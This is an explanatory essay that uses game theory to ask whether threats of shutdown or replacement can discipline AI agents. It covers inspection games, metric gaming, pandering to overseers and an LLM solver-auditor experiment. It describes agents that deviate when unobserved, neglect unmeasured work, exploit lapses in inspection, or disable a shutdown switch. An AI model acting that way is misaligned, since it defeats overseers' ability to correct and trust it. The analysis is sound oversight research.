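# Can the threat of shutdown or replacement make an AI agent behave as its overseer prefers?

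## What game does the threat of removal create?

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Whoever deploys an agent can usually shut it down or replace it, and this power may also help them control how it behaves. If the agent would rather stay in service, and bad conduct makes its removal more likely, it has a reason to behave well even when its own goals favor doing otherwise. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on what the agent and its overseers expect each other to do, so the question falls under game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

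The overseer is the person or organisation that can keep, shut down or replace the agent. Removal means shutdown or replacement, and after either, the agent takes no further actions. The agent complies when it does what the overseer prefers, and deviates when it does what it prefers itself. The overseer does not see whether the agent complied. It sees only a good or bad report, such as an audit or a customer complaint, which is imperfect evidence of what the agent did. A removal rule specifies which reports lead to removal.

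The threat of removal matters only to an agent that persists over time. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) describes personal agents that have an account, a mailbox, a long-term memory and an open-ended stream of tasks, and compares their position to an employee's. Such agents are usually improved with longer prompts, larger models and more computing time. Su observes that none of these methods makes an agent's continued operation depend on how well it has served.

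### Voters, employers and overseers

Economists worked out this logic for politicians and workers long before anyone applied it to software. In *The Control of Politicians*, Barro (1973) considered a self-interested officeholder who profits from public spending above the level voters want. The voters cannot set spending themselves, but they can set a limit below the amount he would choose and refuse to re-elect him if he exceeds it. This brings spending closer to what they want, but only part of the way, even when many rivals would take the job.

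Voters also have trouble knowing what the officeholder did. *Political Accountability Under Moral Hazard* (Acharya, Lipnowski and Ramos, 2023) continues a line of work that began with Barro and includes John Ferejohn's 1986 voting model. When the economy stagnates, voters cannot easily tell mismanagement from bad luck, and they can respond only by re-electing or replacing the incumbent. Economists call this problem moral hazard, in which one party acts for another who cannot observe the action.

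The second model comes from employment. In *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984), a worker chooses between effort and shirking, and the firm catches shirkers only some of the time and fires those it catches. The firm can also raise the wage to make the job worth keeping. An overseer who pays the agent nothing can't do this and has to rely on whatever the agent already values about staying in service.

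Removal also differs from training, the usual way of shaping an AI system. Training adjusts the system's internal parameters until it behaves differently. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the rewards that designers specify for training to an incomplete contract, because no designer can write down everything that matters and so nobody can be sure what the finished system is optimising. An overseer who relies on removal leaves the agent's goals as they are and changes only the consequences of acting on them. A company that rents an agent from a developer is often in this position, since it can end the subscription but can't retrain the model.

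An overseer whose only instrument is removal can either keep the agent or remove it. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), the designer has a richer instrument, which is a schedule of rewards fixed in advance and added to the agent's own payoff from each action.

### The base game

*Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) presents a model of elections that fits the AI case with little change. Some politicians in the model always work hard, and others do so only when it benefits them. The base game below leaves out the first kind and reduces the evidence to a good or a bad report. Each period has three steps.

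1. The overseer looks at the reports so far and keeps the agent or replaces it with a new one. (In the first period there is nothing to decide.)
2. The agent in service complies or deviates, unobserved.
3. A report appears. It is more likely to be bad after deviation than after compliance.

The overseer gets 1 in a period when the agent complies and 0 in a period when it deviates, minus the replacement cost if a replacement took place. An agent in service gets 1 from deviating and 1 − κ from complying. Once removed, it gets 0 in every later period.

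| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | weight the agent puts on a payoff one period later | 0.9 |
| κ | what compliance costs the agent each period | 0.4 |
| q0 | chance of a bad report after deviation | 0.5 |
| q1 | chance of a bad report after compliance | 0.1 |
| c | replacement cost to the overseer | 0.1 |

With these values, an agent that always deviates and never faces removal collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An agent that always complies and is always kept collects 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. The discount factor δ can represent impatience, but the arithmetic would be the same if each deployment had a one-in-ten chance of ending each period for reasons unrelated to the agent's conduct.

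If the overseer removes the agent after any bad report, a deviating agent lasts two periods on average and a complying one lasts ten. Because the reports are noisy, this rule eventually removes even an agent that always complies.

It may seem odd that the overseer in this game cares only about the current period and never keeps or replaces an agent to affect later periods. Kartik and colleagues defend the same assumption for voters. They argue that the many people in an electorate do not coordinate, so each votes for whatever looks better now, and that the assumption rules out elaborate long-term schemes between voters and politicians. They think it also suits other settings where the people in charge come and go, which would include an AI agent that answers to a succession of managers or customers. The assumption fits a single patient institution less well, and such an institution might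 do better than the overseer in the game.

### Best replies, equilibria and empty threats

A strategy specifies what a player will do after everything that player might have seen. A best reply is a strategy that gives a player at least as high a payoff as any other, given the other players' strategies. If the overseer never removes anyone, the agent's best reply is to deviate in every period, which earns it a total of 10 instead of the 6 it would get by complying. If every agent, including every replacement, always deviates, the overseer's best reply is never to remove anyone, because replacing an agent would lower the overseer's payoff by 0.1 and the new agent would deliver nothing either.

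Each of these strategies is a best reply to the other, so together they form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In this equilibrium, the overseer has the power to remove the agent but gains nothing from it. Other removal rules require more calculation. If the overseer removes the agent after every bad report, the agent has to weigh 0.4 now against a greater risk of losing everything afterwards. The inequality that determines which choice is better for the agent is called the incentive condition.

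Some Nash equilibria depend on threats that nobody would carry out. Suppose the reports are perfect (q0 = 1 and q1 = 0). The overseer replaces any agent that has just deviated, and every agent plans to comply in every period, whatever has happened before. An agent that deviates gets 1 and is then removed, while compliance is worth 6, so it has no reason to deviate. The overseer gets 1 every period, loses nothing to replacements, and cannot do better. These strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium.

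But if the agent did deviate, the overseer would keep it. The agent plans to comply from then on, so keeping it brings the overseer 1, while replacing it brings 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The threat that keeps the agent compliant is therefore empty, which goes unnoticed because the agent never deviates.

Subgame perfection excludes such cases. It requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that nobody expects to reach. A subgame is the rest of the game from some point at which everybody knows what has happened so far. An equilibrium in which the agent complies can still meet this requirement. If an agent that has deviated once would go on deviating, the overseer gets 0 from keeping it and 0.9 from replacing it, so the overseer replaces it.

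The definition is harder to apply when the agent's conduct is hidden. In the base game the overseer never learns what the agent did, so strictly speaking no subgame begins after the start. The usual remedy is to apply the same test after every history of public events, here reports and removals. Kartik and colleagues use a related concept, a form of perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which also specifies what the voters believe about the incumbent.

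A refinement, such as subgame perfection, is an added requirement that rules out some equilibria without changing the players, their moves or their payoffs. Letting the overseer bind itself in advance to a removal rule, which economists call commitment, may also reduce the number of possible outcomes, but it does so by changing the game.

### In what sense does an AI agent prefer anything?

The payoffs 1, 0.6 and 0 describe an agent that prefers some outcomes to others, and one may doubt that a program has preferences. Bergemann and colleagues distinguish two readings of "AI preferences". The literal reading is that the preferences are the rewards used to train the system. This reading is hard to use because the first stage of training rewards a language model for predicting the next piece of text, later stages modify the rewards in complicated ways, and it remains unclear what the finished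 system is trying to achieve. The other reading comes from the economic tradition of revealed preference. If a system's choices are coherent and stable, one can represent them as if the system were maximising some quantity, and "preferences" is shorthand for that coherence. They point out that an auctioneer can likewise raise revenue without any theory of how brains produce bids.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held a similar view earlier, that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as though it had them predicts its behaviour well. He called this approach the intentional stance. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, applies it to AI. He expects many people to find Dennett's test too dependent on the observer, and asks whether there are good explanatory reasons to regard the system as a goal-directed agent that chooses between alternatives. His test does not depend on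 what the system is made of, and he notes that humans too are made of parts with no mind of their own. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a philosophy paper, gives the example of a software agent whose many conversations in a day together result in a party. *AI Wellbeing* argues that little connects the conversations unless one ascribes to the agent the goal of holding the party.

LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that AI systems differ from human agents in why they come into conflict with their overseers. Human agents bring their own values to a job, whereas an AI system has only the objective function that somebody programmed, and any conflict arises because no one can specify that function completely. This difference matters little for the base game, because the overseer faces a deployed system that tends to deviate, whatever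 the cause.

However, the sizes of the agent's payoffs matter as well as their ranking, because noisy reports make the agent compare gambles and lasting removal makes it compare present payoffs with future ones. A κ of 0.4 means that complying lowers the agent's payoff by 40% of the difference between serving while acting as it prefers and not serving at all.

The evidence that language models have preferences of this kind is mixed. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues found that models' stated preferences across many scenarios fit a consistent utility function better as the models grow more capable. Hadfield and Koh cite several such results, but they also cite work in which Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell dispute whether the preferences are stable, and they consider the evidence insufficient even for the models of 2025. A model that answers questions consistently also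 may not act consistently over a long deployment. It is therefore safest to read the base game as a description of what follows if an agent's behaviour fits these payoffs.

Su adds that an incentive works only if the agent takes it into account when deciding what to do, so a removal rule that the agent ignores won't change its behavior. Su makes this point without claiming that agents have needs or feelings. Experiments are needed to find out whether present systems take removal into account.

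### What the game takes for granted

The threat works only if removal is a loss to the agent. Shapiro and Stiglitz showed that if a dismissed worker can find an equally good job at once, dismissal is no penalty, and so everyone shirks. Schlicht (1985), in *Dismissal vs. Fines as a Discipline Device*, concluded that firms must pay more than the worker could get elsewhere. The base game assumes such a loss, since the agent gets at least 0.6 a period while serving and 0 once removed. The value of staying is how much better continued deployment is than removal, and for a real AI agent it could be zero. An agent that cares whether a certain goal is pursued, but not who pursues it, loses nothing when a successor with the same goal takes over.

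The reports also have to track what the overseer wants. The game guarantees this by making a bad report more likely after the agent deviates. Outside the game, a report records something measurable, such as a test score or a user's rating. LaCroix lists measures that fail to capture the intended goal among the basic sources of misalignment. An agent that satisfies such a measure but neglects the goal still gets good reports.

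Nothing in the game binds the overseer to its rule, either. With q1 = 0.1, even an agent that always complies gets a bad report about one period in ten, so the overseer will have to replace the agent or drop the threat. If it expects a new agent to behave as well as the present one, replacement lowers the overseer's payoff by 0.1 and brings no benefit.

Finally, the agent in this game has no move that prevents its removal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates a theorem that Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 about agents that can influence whether somebody presses their shutdown button. If such an agent meets certain conditions, including transitive preferences, and prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed, it will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it. The threat of removal can affect the agent's conduct only if the agent values staying in service, but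 that also gives it a reason to disable the switch, since it would gain as much by doing so.

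## How large must the loss from removal be?

Suppose the overseer removes the agent after every bad report, and the agent expects this. (Whether a real overseer would stick to the rule is a separate matter.) An agent that deviates gains κ immediately but raises the chance of a bad report from q1 to q0. After a bad report, it loses everything it would have received in later periods. The threat works if deviating increases the agent's expected loss by at least κ, which depends on how much the later periods are worth to it.

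### The incentive condition

Let W be the total payoff that an agent expects, from the current period onwards, if it always complies. It receives 1 − κ now. With probability 1 − q1 the report is good, and the agent begins the next period in the same position as before, which is again worth W but discounted by δ. With probability q1 the report is bad and the agent gets nothing more. Therefore

W = (1 − κ) + δ(1 − q1)W,

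and solving for W gives

W = (1 − κ)/(1 − δ + δq1).

With the example values, this is 0.6/0.19, or about 3.16. Without removals the total would be 6, so wrongful removals cut the value of staying in service by almost half for a compliant agent.

Multiplying a total by 1 − δ turns it into an average per period, which is on the same scale as κ. Written this way, the value of staying is

V = (1 − δ)(1 − κ)/(1 − δ + δq1),

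or about 0.32 in the example.

Now let the agent deviate once and comply afterwards. It gains κ, but its chance of surviving into the next period falls by q0 − q1, and survival is worth δW. Compliance therefore pays if κ ≤ δ(q0 − q1)W. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives the incentive condition:

(1 − δ)κ ≤ δ(q0 − q1)V.

In the example the left side is 0.04 and the right side about 0.11, so the agent does better by complying. Checking a single deviation is enough, because in a discounted game like this one a longer series of deviations can't benefit the agent unless some single deviation does. *Efficiency Wages* (Acemoglu, 2024) uses the same shortcut for a model of employment. Here an agent that deviates in every period expects 1/0.55, or about 1.82, which is well short of 3.16.

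V itself depends on κ, since a compliant agent has less to lose when compliance is costly. Substituting the formula for V and collecting the terms in κ gives

κ ≤ δ(q0 − q1)/(1 − δ + δq0).

The right side is the largest loss from compliance that the threat can outweigh. In the example it is 0.36/0.55, or about 0.65, so an agent with κ = 0.4 complies.

### What the parameters mean for a deployed agent

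The margin between 0.4 and 0.65 looks comfortable, but it disappears if any one of the parameters gets moderately worse.

| Change to the example | Highest κ the threat can overcome | Does an agent with κ = 0.4 comply? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | Yes |
| δ = 0.5 | 0.27 | No |
| q0 = 0.2 | 0.32 | No |
| q1 = 0.3 | 0.33 | No |
| q1 = 0 | 0.82 | Yes |

Frequent upgrades weaken the threat of removal because they lower δ, even for a patient agent. A company that switches to a newer model whenever one comes out may end the deployment soon, however the agent behaves. At δ = 0.5, the deployment has an even chance of ending each period, so the agent has very little future deployment to protect by behaving well.

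A known retirement date weakens the threat of removal but does not eliminate it. In its last period the agent has nothing left to lose, so it deviates. One period earlier it stands to lose a final period worth 1, but the expected loss, δ(q0 − q1) × 1, is only 0.36, so it deviates then too. In the period before that, the remaining periods are worth 1.45, the expected loss is about 0.52, and the agent complies. With these numbers, the agent deviates only in the last two periods.

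The detection probability q0 depends on the task as much as on the agent. Automatic tests may expose faulty code within minutes, while a misleading summary of a long document may pass unnoticed. The same agent under the same rule could therefore comply in the first task and deviate in the second.

False alarms, whose rate is q1, weaken the threat in two ways. They reduce what the agent can expect from staying, and they reduce how much its conduct affects its chance of removal. At q1 = 0.1, a perfectly compliant agent has about a 65% chance of being removed within ten periods. An overseer could soften the rule by removing the agent after only one bad report in four, chosen at random. A compliant agent would then last 40 periods on average, compared with 10 under the strict rule, and an agent with κ = 0.4 would still comply. But the highest κ that the threat can overcome would fall from 0.65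 to 0.42, so the softer rule leaves little room for error about the agent's payoffs.

The base game also assumes that the temptation is the same in every period. In practice temptations vary, and a threat that works in ordinary periods can fail against a single large one. If the agent complies in ordinary periods, W stays at 3.16, and the threat outweighs a one-time gain of up to 0.9 × 0.4 × 3.16, or about 1.14. That is less than the agent gets from two ordinary periods of compliance. Even if the overseer were certain to notice the deviation, the limit would rise only to about 2.56. An overseer that relies on removal can't keep raising the penalty the way a legislature can raise a fine, because the agent can lose no more than staying is worth to it.

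### The rent that the agent must keep

Rearranging the condition shows that complying is worthwhile for the agent if W is at least κ/(δ(q0 − q1)), which is 0.4/0.36, or about 1.11, in the example. W is the position's surplus over the agent's next best alternative, which economists call a rent. The agent's rent here is 3.16, nearly three times the minimum.

Shapiro and Stiglitz derived the corresponding condition for workers. In their model, effort costs the worker e per unit of time, and a firm catches a shirker at the rate q. The worker makes the effort only if the job is worth at least e/q more than unemployment. If effort costs 1 a month and the firm takes ten months on average to catch a shirker, the job must be worth at least 10 more than unemployment. The firm dismisses the shirkers it catches because a pay cut would only lead them to shirk again.

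The wage that prevents shirking rises with the effort the firm requires and with the rate at which workers leave for reasons unrelated to shirking. It also rises when workers discount the future more heavily or expect to be better off if dismissed, and it falls when detection improves. These results match the table above. However, the firm in this model never mistakes a diligent worker for a shirker, while the overseer in the base game regularly makes that mistake and must leave the agent a larger rent to compensate.

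An overseer that pays no wage can still increase the rent by demanding less. Even with perfect reports (q0 = 1 and q1 = 0), the threat works only if κ is at most δ, or 0.9, so the agent must keep at least 10% of what it would get by acting as it pleases. With the noisy reports of the example, it must keep about 35%. If restrictive instructions raise κ to 0.7, the agent stops trying to keep its place and deviates whenever it can. If the overseer dropped its least important demands and κ fell to 0.6, the agent would comply with the rest.

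Shapiro and Stiglitz also consider other ways to discipline workers, such as requiring a bond that a worker forfeits if caught shirking. The firm would then be tempted to accuse honest workers to keep the money. Removal does not create this temptation, because the overseer collects nothing from a removed agent and has to pay for a replacement. Shapiro and Stiglitz also let firms choose how closely to monitor, and find that stricter monitoring can substitute for higher wages. The loss needed to discipline an AI agent therefore depends heavily on how closely the overseer monitors it, and monitoring also takes resources.

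### When the overseer must choose whether to look

In the base game, the overseer gets a free report every period. In practice, somebody has to read the agent's logs or pay to run a second model that checks its work. If the agent nearly always complies, checking seems wasteful, and the overseer may stop. Game theorists study this problem as the inspection game.

In a one-period model, the agent decides whether to deviate and the overseer decides whether to inspect, neither knowing the other's choice. As before, the overseer gets 1 from compliance and 0 from deviation. Inspecting lowers the overseer's payoff by m and always reveals a deviation. Catching a deviation raises the overseer's payoff by g, which exceeds m. The agent gains κ by deviating and loses L, which exceeds κ, if an inspection leads to its removal.

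| | Overseer inspects | Overseer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent complies | Agent 0, overseer 1 − m | Agent 0, overseer 1 |
| Agent deviates | Agent κ − L, overseer g − m | Agent κ, overseer 0 |

In the only equilibrium, the overseer and the agent both randomise, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its options. Fixed choices are not stable. If the overseer always inspects, the agent complies, and inspection is then a waste of money. If the overseer stops inspecting, the agent deviates, and inspection is worthwhile again.

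The agent is indifferent between deviating and complying when its gain from deviating equals its expected loss, κ = pL, where p is the probability of inspection, so p = κ/L. The overseer is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when the cost of inspecting equals the expected gain from catching a deviation, m = xg, where x is the probability of deviation, so x = m/g. A larger loss L therefore lowers the probability of inspection but doesn't change the probability of deviation.

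With m = 0.1, g = 0.5 and κ = 0.4, harsher removal has the following effect.

| Loss from removal, L | Probability of inspection | Probability of deviation | Overseer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 0.8 |
| 4 | 10% | 20% | 0.8 |

If L doubled and the overseer kept inspecting as often, the agent would stop deviating. The overseer would then find nothing and inspect less, until the agent could again gain by deviating. Making removal worse for the agent therefore changes neither the deviation rate nor the overseer's payoff.

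Tsebelis (1990) reached this conclusion about criminals and the police in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* and argued that it holds under many different conditions. He thought that reducing crime requires changing the payoffs of the police. For an AI agent, this means changing m and g. If an automatic check halves m to 0.05, deviation falls from 20% to 10%.

The difficulty of replacing the agent has the opposite effect, because it reduces what the overseer gains by catching it. Suppose an agent has built up months of memory about its user's affairs. Losing that memory may make removal worse for the agent, but the increase in L only leads to fewer inspections. The memory also makes the agent harder to replace, and if this lowers g from 0.5 to 0.4, deviation rises to 25%. An agent that is harder to replace may therefore behave worse even though it has more to lose.

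*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends the game to inspections that can err. If the overseer loses f by accusing a compliant agent, the deviation probability becomes (m + f)/(g + f). With f = 0.1 it rises from 20% to about 33%, because the overseer is more reluctant to inspect. If inspections instead condemn a deviating agent half the time and a compliant one a tenth of the time, as the reports do in the base game, the inspection rate that makes the agent indifferent is κ/((q0 − q1)L). For L = 2 this rate is 50%, compared with 20% when inspections never err.

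### Objections to the penalty result

The result depends on the overseer deciding each time whether an inspection is worthwhile. If it could commit in advance to inspecting slightly more than 20% of the time when L = 2, the agent would always comply, and the overseer would get nearly 0.98 instead of 0.8. With such a commitment, a harsher penalty would help because the overseer could deter the agent with fewer inspections.

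The result also requires g to stay the same when L changes. A fine breaks this requirement if the inspector collects it, because a higher fine then makes inspection more profitable. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment on an inspection game in which standard theory does predict that fines deter noncompliance, and the fines did deter it. Removal resembles such a fine only if the overseer gains more from removing the agent when the agent loses more, and there is no general reason to expect that.

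People don't fully follow the equilibrium, in which harsher punishment reduces inspection and leaves crime unchanged. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, tested this prediction in a laboratory experiment, and Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, ran further experiments on the inspectors' incentives. Agarwal and colleagues summarise this work and the experiment on fines as showing that inspectors do inspect less when punishment is harsher, but offenders respond to the penalty more than the equilibrium predicts. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, attribute the deterrent effect to the limits of people's strategic reasoning. If they are right, a harsher penalty might have less effect on an AI agent that is good at anticipating its overseer than on people.

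A more recent defence of penalties drops the assumption that anyone calculates an equilibrium. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) models the evolution of finite populations of citizens and inspectors, where chance can eventually eliminate a strategy. High penalties make crime more likely to be the strategy eliminated. Light penalties also suppress crime in the model, and the risk of crime is greatest at intermediate penalties.

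But even in this model, the penalty stops mattering when inspectors are extremely rare compared with citizens. The outcome then depends on whether the initial crime rate is above or below the ratio of the inspection cost to the reward for catching a criminal, the same m/g as before. A few people supervising thousands of agents would be closer to this case than to the one in which high penalties work. The comparison holds only to the extent that agents' strategies spread and die out as the model assumes. Many copies of one AI model that all behave alike would not fit that assumption.

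### An experiment with a solver and an auditor

Agarwal and colleagues tested a version of the inspection game with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small language model for programming. One copy, the solver, received a problem and either wrote a Python program or abstained. The other, the auditor, saw the problem and the program, and either wrote a one-line test meant to expose a bug or abstained. The researchers ran separate tests to check whether the program was correct. They then trained the solver and the auditor in turn with reinforcement learning, over 80 rounds.

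In one version, the researchers kept the same rewards throughout. The auditor gained 1 for exposing a real bug, lost 1 for flagging a correct program, lost 2 for an invalid test, and got nothing for abstaining when the program was wrong. Partway through training, the auditor was abstaining 99.7% of the time, and most of the solver's errors went unnoticed. Using the logic of the inspection game, the researchers explain that as the solver improved, the rewards no longer gave the auditor enough reason to keep inspecting.

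Their own results are consistent with another explanation. At the end of training, this solver still submitted wrong programs in about 60% of samples on problems held out from training, hardly fewer than at the start, so an auditor good at finding bugs would have had plenty to find. The auditor may have stopped inspecting partly because valid tests were hard to write and failed attempts were heavily penalized. A direct test of Tsebelis's claim would also need to vary the solver's penalty alone, which the main comparisons don't do. The experiment does show that an inspector can stop inspecting while errors are still common.

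The researchers also tried a controller that chose among eight sets of rewards during training, favouring those that had recently produced good joint results. This cut the share of wrong programs from 61.9% to 28.6%. With the simplest fixed rewards the share ended at 60.8%, and training the solver alone left it at 62.2%. On LiveCodeBench, a separate collection of programming problems, the solver trained with the controller submitted wrong programs on about 57% of tasks, compared with 84% under the simplest fixed rewards.

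Much of this improvement came from abstaining. On LiveCodeBench, the controller's solver solved fewer problems than the solver with the simplest fixed rewards because it attempted fewer. It chose sensibly which problems to skip, since it failed 99% of them when the researchers forced it to answer. They ran each version only once, so some of the differences between versions may be due to chance.

These rewards and penalties also differ from a threat of removal because they changed the models' parameters during training, so neither model had to foresee a loss and act to avoid it. Agarwal and colleagues say they use "incentivized" to mean only that the training signal makes a behaviour more likely. Their results are therefore evidence about whether an inspector trained this way keeps inspecting, but much weaker evidence about whether a deployed agent would comply to stay in service.

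To keep the auditor checking, they propose sending a random share of the answers it did not flag to a separate judge, which could be a person or another trusted procedure. Both solver and auditor would lose if the judge found an error, so the auditor could no longer avoid all risk by staying silent. Whether this deters the solver still depends on the size of the loss. Suppose the judge never errs, the auditor flags nothing, and the judge reviews 5% of answers. A loss of 2 is then an expected loss of only 0.1, so a solver that gains 0.4 by deviating would still deviate.

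## Does the threat produce what the overseer wants or what the overseer can see?

In the base game, avoiding bad reports means complying. In practice, an agent can earn good reports without forging or hiding anything and still serve the overseer badly.

### Effort moves to the measured task

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder. Opponents thought teachers would drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

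In the version of the model closest to this dispute, an agent divides its attention between tasks and cares only about the total amount of work. It will do a certain amount without any incentive, and up to that amount it divides its time as instructed. If the employer can measure one task but not another, and the unmeasured one is essential, any payment for measured performance draws all the agent's attention to the measured task. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage, even if the agent doesn't mind risk.

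A threat of removal has the same effect. Suppose an AI agent that answers customers' support tickets can work up to ten hours a day, either closing tickets, which the overseer counts, or checking its answers, which nobody records. Serving is worth 1 a day to the agent, and each hour it works beyond the sixth reduces that value by 0.05. The chance of a bad report is 50% if the agent spends no time closing tickets, and falls by four percentage points for each hour it spends closing them. As before, δ is 0.9.

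Without a threat, the agent works six hours and splits them evenly if the overseer tells it to. If the overseer removes the agent after any bad report, an even split carries a 38% chance of removal each day, so following the instruction is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.62), or about 2.26 in total. Closing tickets for ten hours is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 4.21, and no other division of its time is worth more.

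Whether this helps the overseer depends on how the two tasks combine. The benefit might be the product of the hours spent on each task if unchecked answers are worthless, or the sum of those hours if each task is useful without the other.

| Overseer's benefit | No threat: 3 hours closing, 3 checking | Threat: 10 hours closing |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the hours | 9 | 0 |
| Sum of the hours | 6 | 10 |

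Neglecting the checks makes a bad report less likely, so in the notation of the base game, q1 is 0.38 and q0 is 0.10. Because q0 − q1 is negative, the incentive condition can't hold. An agent that values its place more has a stronger reason to neglect the checks, and its reports are still true because it did close the tickets.

A milder threat doesn't solve the problem. If the overseer removed the agent after only one bad report in four, the agent would still spend all ten hours closing tickets. It has no preference between the tasks, so even a small difference in the risk of removal decides how it divides its time. To avoid this, the overseer would have to ignore the ticket count and give up the four extra hours of work. That works only if the agent does useful work without pressure, which may be true of a language model trained to follow instructions but not of an agent with other uses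 for its time.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also propose giving the measured and unmeasured tasks to different agents. One agent could close tickets for ten hours under threat of removal while another checked answers for six hours without a threat. The product of the hours would be 60, compared with 36 if two unthreatened agents split both tasks evenly. But the overseer couldn't hold the checker to account. Holmstrom and Milgrom also concede that some jobs can't be divided this way, because a worker can always trade care for speed. Writing an answer and getting it right may be similarly inseparable.

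The employer can also forbid activities that compete with the unmeasured work. Many offices ban personal phone calls, and a ban is easier to enforce than a limit of 2% of working hours. An overseer could similarly cut off an agent's access to tools it doesn't need for the job. However, the best policy may ban one activity and allow a less valuable one, if the agent would be tempted to spend too much time on the first. The overseer also can't ban closing tickets, because that is part of the job.

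The evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite for their theory is indirect. Anderson and Schmittlein found that electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than independent representatives, where individual sales were hard to measure. This fits the prediction that poor measurement goes with weaker incentives and more restrictions. But the theory offers two separate explanations of the pattern, so the finding can't show which mechanism produced it.

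### Doing what the overseer already believes is right

Better measurement of effort doesn't help when the overseer is mistaken about what the agent should do. In 2001, Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts studied this problem in elections. They define pandering as a politician choosing the policy that voters think is best while knowing that another would serve them better.

Snyder (2011) gives the example of Earl Warren, the governor of California, who was seeking re-election in 1950 amid public fear of communism. He proposed a law requiring all state employees to swear that they weren't communists, only seven months after denouncing a similar oath for university staff. His later writings show that he thought the law violated the spirit of the First Amendment and was unlikely to work.

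Voters and overseers can create this incentive even when they judge sensibly. Suppose action A is right 70% of the time and action B 30%. Half of all agents are skilled and always know which is right, while the rest judge correctly 60% of the time. If all agents follow their own judgement, skilled agents choose B 30% of the time and unskilled ones 46%. An overseer that sees an agent choose B, and doesn't yet know how it turned out, should put the chance that the agent is skilled at about 39%. A new agent has a 50% chance of being skilled, so the overseer replaces the current one if replacement is easy.

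After A, the chance that the agent is skilled is about 56%, so the overseer keeps the agent unless it learns that the choice was wrong, since only an unskilled agent chooses wrongly. After B, the overseer keeps the agent only if it learns that the choice was right. Snyder describes the same "asymmetric burden of proof" in a 2010 model by Scott Ashworth and Shotts.

Now consider a skilled agent that knows B is right. Let p be the chance that the overseer learns the result before deciding whether to keep the agent. Choosing A lets the agent stay with probability 1 − p, and choosing B with probability p. If the agent gains g from doing the right thing and loses L if removed, it chooses B only when

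g ≥ (1 − 2p)L.

With g = 0.4 and p = 0.3, the agent does the right thing only if L, its loss from removal, is at most 1. An agent with L = 2 panders, though it would have chosen B without the threat. A larger L makes pandering more likely when p is below one half and supports the right choice only when p is above one half.

The obvious remedy is to wait for the results before judging the agent, but a bad agent stays in service in the meantime. The overseer could instead ask for a second opinion, but Ashworth and Shotts found that this can backfire. In their model, informed media commentary usually reduces pandering. Yet even unbiased commentators make mistakes, and a politician may avoid a good but unpopular policy for fear that commentators will wrongly criticise it. Politicians can sometimes choose good policies more freely when commentators criticise only on overwhelming evidence. An overseer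 that has a second AI model review the agent's decisions should therefore check how often the reviewer criticises surprising decisions that turn out to be right.

An overseer that stops threatening the agent may still get distorted advice, because pandering can also occur without any threat of removal. *Pandering to Persuade*, by Che, Dessein and Kartik, considers an adviser who knows more about several projects than the decision-maker does. The two share the same preferences over the projects but differ on the value of choosing none of them. The adviser favours projects that look better, even when both would gain more from another project. If the decision-maker can't pay the adviser, some pandering remains even under the best decision rule the decision-maker could commit to.

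### Universal inaction or universal reform

The agent usually keeps working after the decision. Liu (2026), in *Motivating Careerists*, studies an agent that decides whether to launch a reform and then how much effort to put into it. The agent knows whether the reform is good, but the overseer doesn't. A bad reform always fails, while a good one succeeds with probability e, the agent's effort. Effort e lowers the agent's payoff by e²/λ.

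The overseer gains v if a reform succeeds, loses v if it fails, and gets 0 from the status quo. An aligned agent shares these payoffs, while a misaligned one loses v from any reform, whether or not it succeeds. Either kind of agent also gets R if the overseer keeps it. The overseer wants to end up with an aligned agent, and a replacement is as likely to be aligned as the original agent was at the start.

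Consider an example with v = 1, λ = 0.25 and R = 5, where half of all reforms are good and 40% of agents are aligned. If the overseer sees only whether the agent launched a reform, there is an equilibrium in which every agent launches one. Even agents that know their reform is bad launch it, because the overseer would take inaction as a sign of misalignment and replace them. But the overseer keeps every agent that launches a reform, so the threat gives agents no reason to work on it. Aligned agents with a good reform choose e = 0.25 because they care about the result, and all other agents make no effort. Only 5% of reforms succeed, and the overseer's average payoff from them is −0.9.

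In another equilibrium, no agent launches a reform. The overseer learns nothing about the agents and keeps them all. It would also keep an agent that launched a reform, but since agents are kept either way, they have no reason to launch one. Even an aligned agent with a good reform would get −0.75 from launching it, because the effort needed for a high chance of success outweighs the benefit of success. The overseer gets 0, which is better than −0.9, but it never benefits from what the agents know.

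Liu shows that universal inaction is an equilibrium whether or not the overseer can also see results and effort. A refinement that attributes an unexpected move to the type of agent with the most to gain from it doesn't rule out this equilibrium. Liu sets the equilibrium aside as uninteresting, which makes sense in a study of how information affects reforms, but an overseer can't assume that it won't happen.

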